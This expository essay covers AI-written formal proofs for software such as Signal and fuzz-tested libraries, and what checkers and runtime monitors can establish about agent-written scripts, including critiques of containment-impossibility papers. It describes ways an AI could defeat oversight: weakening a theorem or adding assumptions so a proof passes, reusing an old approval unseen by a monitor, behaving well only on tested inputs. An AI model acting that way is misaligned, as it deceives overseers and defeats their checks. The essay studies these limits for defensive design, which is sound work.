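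A fuzz test is already most of a specification, because it fixes which function to call, how to call it and what counts as a failure. It only lacks the words "for every input". As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, Anthropic and Theorem converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements automatically, and Claude then had to prove them. For one test program, the statement is roughly:

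*for every string of bytes shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a check that programmers put in their code to stop the program if something they rely on is false.

There are more than 2 to the power 500 million such strings, so no fuzzer could try them all. A fuzzer may miss even a simple bug. If a program crashes only when eight particular bytes have one particular value, trying every possible value at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Good fuzzers do better by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, but they can't guarantee finding the bug.

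A proof works differently. Suppose a program reads a number n from the first byte of a file, then copies the next n bytes into a block of memory with room for 100. Proving this safe requires an invariant, like the one that kept the drone within 1 metre of its height. A natural choice is "before each write, the program has copied fewer than 100 bytes". But one byte can hold any number up to 255, so the program may copy 255 bytes, and the proof attempt fails at a step that points to the bug.

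The developers can fix the program by making it reject any n above 100. Before each write, the program has copied fewer than n bytes, and n is now at most 100, so the invariant holds for every possible file.

Failed proof attempts like this one can be very useful for finding bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, the same kind of mistake as in the example. Some of the bugs had escaped detection for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

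The finished proofs cover 239 test programs and contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, an average of roughly 750,000 lines per program. In one example from OpenNET, the proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq checks every step, so nobody needs to read all 180 million lines, which would take almost six years at one line per second without a break.

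### What the no-crash proofs leave out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that the guarantees apply only to particular entry points in each library, in a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V processors have a fairly simple instruction set, which makes them easier to describe mathematically.

| What the proofs assume | What they leave out |
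|---|---|
| One compiled test program | Functions that the test never calls, and other versions of the library |
| RISC-V instructions | The x86 and ARM binaries that most people run |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger files |
| A single thread | Bugs that occur only when two threads use the same memory |
| Static linking with musl, a small C library | Programs that load shared libraries, or use the more common glibc |
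| Linux and the hardware behave as modelled | Kernel bugs and hardware faults |

"No crash" is also a weak property. A program that ignores its input and exits immediately never crashes, and a compression library can return the wrong file without crashing. For one important library, the Linux kernel's implementation of the common compression format zlib, Claude proved the stronger property that the code follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the format. This proof needed a specification of the correct output, which the fuzz tests don't provide.

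The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. A week after Anthropic published its results, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. x86 is much harder to verify, according to Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Before reaching its own first line, a simple C program with glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version, while the version that glibc selected on Zellic's machine takes 316, with 45 jumps.

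When a program starts, glibc picks the fastest version of each function for the processor it is running on. Leip's theorem therefore assumes the exact type of processor in the firm's test machine. If a cloud provider moves the program to a newer server, it may run different instructions, which the proof does not cover. This is a system change even though the binary is the same. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins, as long as it doesn't output anything it shouldn't.

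### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Signal's protocol encrypts conversations in the Signal app, Google Messages and WhatsApp. Two phones first agree on a shared secret in a handshake called PQXDH, then keep changing their keys as they exchange messages. The changing keys provide two of the properties that Google DeepMind proved.

The key for the first message is k₁, and each later key is kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ), where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Both phones delete each key after using it. A thief who steals k₅ cannot work backwards to k₄, so the earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

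But the thief can still compute k₆ = H(k₅) and read everything that follows. To prevent this, the phones regularly agree on a new random secret s and mix it in, so that k₆ = H(k₅, s). If the thief has lost access to the phone by then and doesn't know s, later messages are secret again, which is called post-compromise security. Signal's actual scheme, the Triple Ratchet, is more complicated and includes a part designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

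Cryptographers had already verified much of this design, but the code that implements it could still contain mistakes. If one of them left k₄ in memory, for instance, a thief could read the fourth message even though the protocol was sound.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe their proofs in *AlphaProof Code* as the first to link a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Researchers and AI models first wrote the specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every one. Agents based on Google's Gemini then wrote proofs about the compiled program. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, confirmed that it proved the approved specification.

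EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the program as a small command-line program, linked with Signal's library libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. It is smaller than headlines about "verifying Signal" might suggest. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* gives the library version as 0.105.4, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors running Linux, and reports ten theorems. The whole project took four weeks.

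Figures for the size of the proof differ. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on the same day, gives "over three million lines" for the proof of the core cryptographic protections. The smaller figure may leave out part of the development.

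Reports also disagree about how much the agents flagged for closer human review. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* puts it at roughly 1% of the proof, while EconoTimes puts it at roughly 1% of the codebase. One per cent of the 6.5 million lines of proof would be 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted part.

### What the Signal theorems assume about cryptography

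The theorems come from two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect. An attacker can intercept, copy and reorder messages, but learns nothing from an encrypted message without the key. A computational proof is closer to reality. It treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with limited computing time, and shows that an attacker with a realistic chance of success could also break one of the underlying cryptographic functions.

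Google DeepMind proved in the computational model that messages stay secret and authentic against ordinary attackers, with forward secrecy and post-compromise security. For a future attacker with a quantum computer, it proved only that the handshake stays secret, using a symbolic proof. So these results don't prove the whole program safe against quantum computers.

Both kinds of proof assume that the underlying functions are secure. If a practical attack on one of these functions were found, the theorems would remain true but would no longer guarantee that messages were secure. The program would not have changed, so even a perfect record of its binaries and updates would not reveal the failed assumption.

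The proofs also leave out group chats, key generation, the use of one account on several devices, and leaks through timing or power consumption. They don't directly cover the Android and iPhone apps or WhatsApp's software. They also don't cover a phone with spyware on it, because an attacker who can read the screen doesn't need to break the encryption.

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered. To test whether it could have found any, the team put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic theorems. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes *WIRED*'s account of the test in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) and comments that the project "seems like a good thing".

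Google described the method as computationally demanding, and the work built partly on earlier proofs about Signal that people had produced without AI. Swarat Chaudhuri, who led the paper, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could scale to all software.

### Why an unreliable AI can write a reliable proof

Rice's theorem did not prevent this work, because each proof concerns only one program. Claude needed one argument for each test program, and good code usually works for reasons its programmers could explain.

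Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because failed attempts do no harm. When an attempt fails, as many do, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. In the worst case, the program remains unproved.

This only works if the AI cannot change what it has to prove. An AI that can't prove "the program never crashes" could weaken the statement to "the program never crashes on an empty file", or add "the program never crashes" to its assumptions. A proof checker would accept either proof, because each is valid for the statement and assumptions the AI wrote. The checker must therefore compare the theorem with a statement that the AI cannot edit, and reject any new assumptions. This is why AlphaProof Code checks every proof against the approved specification.

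Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, divided the work in a similar way. People kept control of the formal models and specifications, agents wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The agents proved 22 theorems about liblzma, a widely used compression library, and needed 1,595 sessions for the function `lzma_decode` alone. The work also exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the C code, which different compilers could handle differently.

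### A proof about the wrong program

liblzma is also a good example of why the choice between source code and binary matters. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in release packages of the library. The malicious code was not in the ordinary C source. Scripts in the packages inserted it while the library was being built. A proof about the C source would have remained correct, but users would still have installed the backdoor.

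A proof about the binary avoids this problem and removes the compiler from the trusted base. It still depends on a formal model of the processor. If the model is wrong about one rarely used instruction, every proof about a program with that instruction may be wrong. But each processor family has only one such model, so many projects can share and test it. *sail-x86* (2026), for example, presents a formal model of x86-64 for machine-code verification.

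The risk is greater when somebody writes a new formal model for each program. The difference between a program and its model can be very small. For example, adding 1 to an ordinary whole number always gives a larger number, but adding 1 to the largest 64-bit unsigned integer gives 0. If the model uses ordinary whole numbers for a 64-bit counter, an engineer may correctly prove that the model's counter never returns to 0, even though the program's counter can.

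AI models make many such mistakes. In SysMoBench, a 2025 benchmark in which they write formal models of real computer systems, conformance to the real code was only about 46%. Current AI models may well do better, but even a much smaller error rate would matter, because a proof about a formal model that doesn't match the code is no evidence about the code.

One safeguard is to test the formal model against the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions line by line into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. In one function, for example, addition and subtraction wrap around past 2⁶⁴, as they do in the C original. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A different agent then had to accept the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed,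 about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

Anthropic and Theorem used a similar test for another part of their project, a new interpreter for a subset of Python. They had a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves, but the description could have been wrong. To check it, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so differed because of known edge cases. Tests like these make large mistakes in a formal description unlikely, but they can't rule out small ones.

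A second proof can close the gap between a formal model and the code. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, blockchain developers at category.xyz describe how they first proved properties of a formal model of their balance checks, and found a design bug before anyone had written the code. They later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, so the first proof applies to the function as well.

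### A proof of the wrong statement

Even if the formal model is exactly right, the theorem may guarantee less than its readers think. The statement "for every input that is shorter than 10 bytes and longer than 20 bytes, the program does not crash" is true of every program, including one that always crashes, because no such input exists. In a real specification, the contradictory assumptions may be hundreds of lines apart, which makes the contradiction much harder to see.

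FaithformBench, which tests how well AI translates ordinary statements into formal ones, contains an example with an impossible hypothesis like this. On the benchmark, 89.5% of the formal statements compiled, meaning the proof assistant accepted them as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. So roughly a third of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning. The proof assistant can't detect this because the intended meaning isn't part of its input.

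People make these mistakes too. CLEVER is a set of 161 programming tasks in Lean, each with a reference specification that the benchmark's designers had accepted. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it with three AI systems and found that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably wrong. The error rate is worrying because human review of specifications is the main safeguard in almost all the projects described here, although benchmark tasks probably get less scrutiny than the security goals of a messaging app. More hopefully, AI found errors that people had overlooked.

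Google DeepMind's test with the two old bugs shows that the security theorems the buggy programs violated are not empty. A theorem with impossible assumptions would be true of the buggy programs too. To prove a violation, the agents had to find a situation in which all the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the test covered only the symbolic theorems, not the computational ones.

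### The critics and the size of the trusted base

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that Claude had formalised one of Anthropic's software packages and produced 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others dismissed the exercise as theatre.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) partly agree with the critics. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a fully automatic run of this kind does not show that the code is correct. A checked proof applies only to its own formal model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right model, assumptions and properties. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but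 the error rates above support it.

The best reply is that the part people must trust has become much smaller. For Signal, the 26,000 trusted lines are 0.4% as long as the proof. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer working full time would need about six and a half weeks to read the trusted lines and more than 30 years to read the proof. Leip adds that much of this work is done only once, because later projects can reuse the proof checker and the processor model. Only the statements about the new program need a fresh review.

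Anthropic's no-crash statements came from fuzz tests that the libraries' developers had written, so Claude had little opportunity to misstate them. Automatic translation reduces the risk further. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) uses Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. A translator can have bugs too, but correcting a bug fixes the problem for every program it translates.

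These replies are more convincing for properties that already have precise definitions. "No crash" means much the same thing for every program, and cryptographers have spent decades refining the definition of forward secrecy. For most software, nobody has written down goals this precise, and a short trusted base doesn't help if the goals in it are wrong.

### What this means for an AI system

An AI system contains a lot of ordinary software besides its neural network. A customer-service chatbot, for instance, has code that encrypts the connection, a parser that reads incoming messages, access checks that control who may open which records, and a runtime that loads the network's weights and does the arithmetic. Engineers could write a specification for each of these programs and ask an AI to find a proof that the code meets it.

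The runtime would probably be the hardest to verify. The weights are an input to the runtime, so a theorem could state that it does not crash on any weights file up to a certain size. But Anthropic's limit of 64 MB would be too small even for VGG-16, the image classifier in the verification competition, whose 138 million parameters take up about 550 MB at 32 bits each. Large networks also run on graphics processors with thousands of parallel threads, and Anthropic's proofs assume a single thread.

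Suppose the engineers managed all this, and the supplier then replaced the chatbot's AI model over a weekend, as in the earlier example. If the new weights have the same format and fit within the size limit, the old no-crash theorem still applies, because it covers every permitted file. As in the Simplex design, the proof remains valid after the network is replaced, but here only because it does not cover what the weights make the network do. The chatbot may still start promising refunds that the company does not offer, even though the connection stays encrypted and the software does not crash.

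If Signal releases a new version of libsignal, or somebody compiles the old version with a newer compiler, the machine instructions change and the theorem about the old binary no longer covers the program in use. The engineers then need a new proof, which should take less than the original four weeks because they can probably reuse most of the specifications and parts of the old proof.

Writing a new proof may still take too long in an emergency. Suppose researchers discover an attack on a cryptographic function that the old proof assumed to be secure. The company can publish a fix within hours, but a new proof might take days. Until then, it must choose between the old program, whose proof relies on a false assumption, and the fixed program, which is unproved but probably safer. Most users would be better off with the fixed program.

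## Approving agent-written programs: what no checker can decide

The proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries each concerned a program that people had picked in advance. An AI agent that writes code can keep producing new programs, and something has to determine whether each one may run. Suppose a company lets an agent write scripts to tidy its sales records, and installs a checker that reads each script and approves or refuses it before it can run on the company's computers.

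*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines the limits of such a checker. To make the checker's job as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the requirements are fixed and precisely stated, and that the checker can read the code and has no time limit. The only condition is that each verdict must rest on evidence that a computer can check in finite time. For example, the number of steps a script takes to delete a file can serve as evidence that it does so, because anyone can run the script for that many steps and look. A checker can approve every program in a category, and no others, exactly when membership is confirmable, meaning that every program in the category has evidence of this kind. Safety is not confirmable, so no checker can approve every safe script without also approving some unsafe ones.

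### Run a computation, then do the forbidden thing

Suppose the forbidden action is deleting the customer database. Take any program M, with its input, and let the agent submit this script:

*Run M in isolation. If M stops, delete the database.*

The script first runs M and then, if M stops, deletes the database. So the script is safe exactly when M never stops.

Suppose a checker eventually approved every safe script and never approved an unsafe one. To find out whether M stops, we could submit the script to the checker and run M at the same time. If M stops, we will see it stop, and if it doesn't, the script is safe and the checker will eventually approve it. Either way, we would get the right answer in finite time. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker can't exist.

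The computation in the script can also be a famous open problem:

*For n = 4, 6, 8 and so on: if n is not the sum of two primes, delete the database.*

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The script is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but any evidence strong enough to justify approving the script would also prove the conjecture.

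A new mathematical proof can show that a previously undecided script is safe. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a statement weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, with a proof checked in Lean. The statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A script that deletes the database if it finds an exception to this statement is now provably safe. A checker can keep adding scripts to its approved list in this way, but the list will never include every safe script.

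### Prohibitions, secrets and unanswered requests

Pérez-Acle considers three requirements. The first is a prohibition, such as "never delete the database". The second is that a script's published report must not depend on a secret, which is either 0 or 1. The third is that the script must eventually answer every request.

For each requirement, we ask whether a checker can eventually confirm every violation, and whether it can eventually confirm every case of compliance. A checker can confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the script until it breaks the rule. The scripts below show that this is the only one of these tasks a checker can do. In each script, M stands for an arbitrary program.

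| Requirement | Script | If M stops | If M never stops | What no checker can fully confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete the database | Run M, then delete it | Violates | Complies | Compliance |
| The report does not depend on the secret | Run M, then publish the secret | Violates | Complies | Compliance |
| The report does not depend on the secret | If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M, then publish 0 | Complies | Violates | Violations |
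| Every request gets an answer | On request number n, run M for n steps. If M has stopped, loop forever. Otherwise, answer | Violates | Complies | Compliance |
| Every request gets an answer | On any request, run M, then answer | Complies | Violates | Violations |

In every row, one verdict depends on M never stopping. No general method can confirm that a program never stops, so none can confirm that verdict.

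A checker can still catch many leaks. If a script publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other, two runs expose it. The difficult case is a script that has published something in one run and nothing yet in the other, because the second run may only be slow. Here the result depends on the assumption that the observer cannot time the runs. An attacker who can time them learns the secret if an answer appears after a second in one case and after an hour in the other. If the requirement also forbids timing differences, every violation happens at a definite moment, so a checker can confirm it, but the checker still cannot confirm compliance.

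Pérez-Acle also proves a general rule for requirements about visible behaviour. A category of programs is confirmable exactly when a finite record of what a program does can establish that it belongs there, and a computer can list all such records. A program that has done nothing so far could still do anything next, so no checker can fully confirm the category containing the program that stays silent forever.

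The requirement "The script writes a signed log entry before doing anything else on this request" is confirmable, because a short record establishes it and nothing the script does later can undo it. The same requirement for every possible request is not confirmable, since a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

### What watching a running agent can establish

The theory of monitorability deals with a related question about a single run: whether a runtime monitor can determine, from the finite record so far, if the run satisfies a property. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes the standard classification of these records. A record is good if the property holds however the run continues, bad if the property fails however the run continues, and ugly if no continuation can make the record good or bad. A property is monitorable if no record is ugly.

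"The agent never deletes a customer's message" is monitorable, because a single deletion would show that the agent had broken the rule. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not monitorable if requests can keep arriving, because after any record, however long, the agent might still answer every request or might ignore the next one forever.

A property can be monitorable even if the monitor never reaches a verdict, as happens here if the agent never deletes a message. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) makes the related point that a record can show no violation without showing that the property is satisfied. A monitor also can't distinguish between two histories that produce the same log. If the log records that somebody approved an action but not which task the approval was for, the agent can reuse an old approval for a new task without the monitor detecting it.

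A monitor can sometimes infer from later events whether an error it couldn't see has occurred. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give the example of a system in which a hidden error may occur. The system later enters either a visible recovery mode, which it uses only after an error, or a visible success mode, which it enters only if no error occurred. The property is monitorable even though the error is invisible and the system may wait arbitrarily long before entering either mode.

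Once a run has finished, many questions become easy to answer, whether the answer is yes or no. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of agents that share data. One fault it detects is an agent reading the same item twice and getting different values because another agent changed it in between. The complete log shows whether this happened.

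The properties that matter for drift take all these forms:

| Property | Kind of drift | What observation can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Every measured input stays in the range the proof assumes | Input drift | Violations |
| The deployed weights stay identical to the verified ones | System change | Violations |
| The agent never deletes a customer's message | Goal drift | Violations |
| The agent always eventually returns to its task after a detour | Goal drift | Neither |
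| The agent would take the same actions whether or not it was being tested | Goal drift | Neither in general, because one run shows only one of the two cases |
| The agent deleted no customer's message in yesterday's finished run | Goal drift | Both, from a complete log |

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate which approves or blocks each action before it happens can enforce only prohibitions, and only those for which it can recognise when the record of actions so far is still acceptable. Such a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers, but not a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It can't take back a payment that the agent never confirms, and if it blocks a payment, it may block one that the agent would have confirmed.

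### Time limits and finite computers

One objection is that real computers are finite. A company can also stop every script after T steps, which makes all three requirements decidable if the requirement about answers covers a finite list of requests. The checker can run the script for T steps and see what happens.

It would be more useful if the checker could get the answer faster by reading the code. Consider this script:

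*Run the checker on this script. If it approves, delete the database. If it refuses, stop.*

A program can obtain a copy of its own code by a standard construction, so such a script exists. If the checker approves the script well before the time limit, the script deletes the database, and if the checker refuses it, the script does nothing harmful. Either verdict is wrong. The checker can be right only if it takes so long that the script runs out of time before acting on the verdict.

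Pérez-Acle therefore proves that, on computers that simulate programs efficiently, an always-correct checker must sometimes use nearly the whole time limit, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running the checker inside the script. In the worst case, checking the script is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

Limiting memory similarly makes the question decidable, but for scripts with m bits of memory, the time an always-correct checker needs in the worst case grows in proportion to 2ᵐ. For only 80 bits, 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

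This result applies only to checkers that are always right and always give an answer. A checker that may return "unknown" can be much faster. The script also has to contain the checker's code, so a company could exclude it by accepting only scripts shorter than the checker. But that limit would not exclude the Goldbach script, which is one line long.

### How often random programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on scripts built to defeat them, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each script for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran each script for half the limit, were wrong every time.

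He then generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a very simple computer. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for 8 steps wrongly approved 30.2%. With 16 steps the figure fell to 2.9%, and with 32 steps to 0.2%. With 64 steps the test missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and with 128 or more it missed none.

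Longer tests did not solve the problem for secrets. From 64 steps up to 4,096, the test still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle found that each of these programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

The simulations show that the obstacle is rare among random programs, which is only mild reassurance about programs written by agents. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose true status his methods could not determine, and these are likely to include some of the hardest to decide. Real software also delays actions on purpose. An ordinary script might delete old files after 30 days, and a malicious script can wait just as long. The Goldbach script passed every test up to a million steps. A similar script that searched for a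 square of at least one million failed at step 1,001, so the tests do catch violations that come early enough.

### A list with everything needed and nothing forbidden

The company doesn't need a verdict on every possible script. It needs to admit the scripts that do its work and exclude all the unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle writes this as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where O is the set of programs that the checker must admit, A is the set it does admit, and P is the set of all permitted programs. If some decidable set A fits between O and P, a checker can use it and always reach a verdict. Safe programs outside O may be left out.

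For the sales records, the company could design a small language with commands to read a row, add numbers and write a report. Loops run once per row, no command deletes anything, and scripts have no access to the secret. Every script in this language therefore obeys the prohibition, reveals nothing about the secret and eventually finishes. The checker only has to confirm that the script is written in the language. Nobody can write the Goldbach script in it, because that script needs a loop with no limit.

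The list also excludes safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for tiny machines with three to five states, using the crudest possible lists. A list of machines with no forbidden action anywhere contained 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For secrets, the share of compliant machines included in a list of machines that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. In practice the loss may be smaller, since an agent can often rewrite a refused script in an acceptable form.

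Several systems already work this way. Linux lets users load small eBPF programs into its kernel, but only if a verifier can prove them safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, imposes a form of time limit by charging "gas" for computation and stopping a transaction when its gas runs out.

Proof-carrying code, in which the author submits a proof along with the program, is more flexible. An agent that can write such proofs may use any programming language that has a formal model.

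Some safe programs still have no acceptable proof. Here is one:

*Search for a proof of this script's safety that the checker would accept. If you find one, delete the database.*

If the checker accepted a proof that the script is safe, the script would find that proof and delete the database, so a sound checker can't accept one. The search therefore never succeeds, and the script is safe. It is only slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built such scripts for four simple checkers, and none of the checkers approved the script built for it. But the company loses nothing by refusing such a script, because the script does no useful work.

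The guarantee from an admission list also survives some kinds of drift. As in the Simplex design, it still holds after an update to the untrusted part, here the agent's model, or a change in the agent's effective goal. But it depends on the language. If a new version of the reporting language adds a command that deletes rows, being written in that language no longer shows that a script is safe.

### The earlier argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

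The script that runs M and then does harm comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). They used it to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans. They then argued that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would receive inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and concluded from this that containing such a machine is impossible in principle.

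The proof about arbitrary programs is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on the paper's definition, which requires a control strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm *and let it act in every other case*. This makes O equal to P, so the strategy has to admit every harmless action. A strategy that blocks all harmful actions and some harmless ones doesn't count as containment under this definition, although most people would accept it as such.

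Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs but rejected them because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would need one to solve hard problems. However, the programs an AI system is allowed to run on other people's computers need not be in the same language as the system itself. An agent written in Python can still be limited to the reporting language. The restriction may make the agent too much less useful, and a very capable system might find a way around it, but neither difficulty follows from the halting problem.

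The study drew a lot of press attention when a journal published it in 2021. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote it, explained in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that if a containment algorithm gave no answer, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. This fairly describes a checker that must approve every safe program, but a checker with a decidable list always answers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

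There has since been progress on one of the paper's examples, the busy beaver. A busy beaver is the machine of a given size that does the most before stopping, and no algorithm can find it for every size. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof checked in Rocq.

### Complexity and what a verifier can prove

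*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a string of a million random coin flips almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits.

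Hasan lets x encode an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow, and writes P(x) for "the output follows the policy". He proves that for any sound proof system and every large enough n, no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

has a proof. The argument is short. If such proofs existed, a program could search for the first one and print the x it mentions. This program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to store n. For large n, that is fewer than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

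From this he concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about proving P(x) and K(x) > n together. That combined claim has no proof because K(x) > n has none, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s, but P(x) may be easy to prove by itself.

Suppose a car's record contains a million bits of noisy camera data and a speed of 40, and the policy is that the speed must not exceed 50. Anyone can confirm that the car complied by reading the speed, even though the record's high complexity is unprovable. Hasan's remedy of attaching a proof of P(x) to each case is sensible, but it would not help if the proof system contained no such proof. Pérez-Acle's script that searches for a proof of its own safety is a better example of a real limit, because the missing proof there is of safety itself.

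### Will a program that changes itself stay safe?

Some agents can edit their own code, prompts or tools. A proof about the current version is then not enough, because the engineer also wants to know whether the next version will be safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to this question.

Let Φ be the update rule, which turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita says that x preserves safety if

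x is safe exactly when Φ(x) is safe.

He assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour. Whether a program preserves safety then depends only on what it computes, so by Rice's theorem the question is undecidable unless all programs preserve safety or none do.

The assumption excludes many real updates. Two chatbots with different weights can give identical answers, and the same training step may change those answers differently. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe. This excludes every prohibition, because a program with no output violates none. This second gap is easy to repair, because the proof needs only one program that preserves safety and one that doesn't.

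A more serious problem is that his definition also counts an unsafe program that stays unsafe as preserving safety. The engineer has already proved that the current version is safe and only wants to know whether the next one is. Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts his claim that no algorithm can answer this question either. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the update stops it from answering on any input except 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always prints "no" is always right.

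A corrected version of the claim holds for some update rules. Suppose the current script prints the text of a program M and stops, which is harmless. The update replaces it with "run M, then delete the database". The engineer knows that the current script is safe, but the next one is safe exactly when M never stops. So even a complete proof about the current script may not help predict whether the next one is safe.

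Gumbau Mezquita draws two further conclusions that depend on narrow definitions. He proves that a system can fool any verifier that examines its behaviour on finitely many inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This result applies to testing, but not to verifiers that read the code or weights. The proof about the two-unit ReLU network covered infinitely many inputs with only two cases. He also argues that a general AI needs an equally general supervisor, which needs another supervisor, and so on forever. But a small, fixed proof checker can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

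*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses a similar argument to show that no computable procedure can correctly certify in every case whether a system is generally intelligent, even if the system runs the procedure on itself. It also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make such a property false when a system only just meets its target. If the target is success on 99% of tasks and an agent succeeds on exactly 99%, replacing one task in a million with a harder one can take it below the target. If it succeeds on 99.5%, the mix can shift by almost half a percentage point before the guarantee fails.

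Gumbau Mezquita's main conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example that suggests this is too strong. An agent repairs a program with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate combines the first two inputs, another combines the last two, and a third combines the results. The agent may change each of the first two gates to AND, OR or XOR any number of times, but the final gate must remain AND.

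When the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, the second gate always outputs 0, because AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when both inputs are 0. The final AND gate therefore outputs 0 too. This holds for all nine programs the agent can produce, even if it keeps switching between them forever. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such an agent isn't general, since he defines generality as unrestricted self-modification. But then the impossibility depends on the changes being unrestricted, and doesn't follow from change alone.

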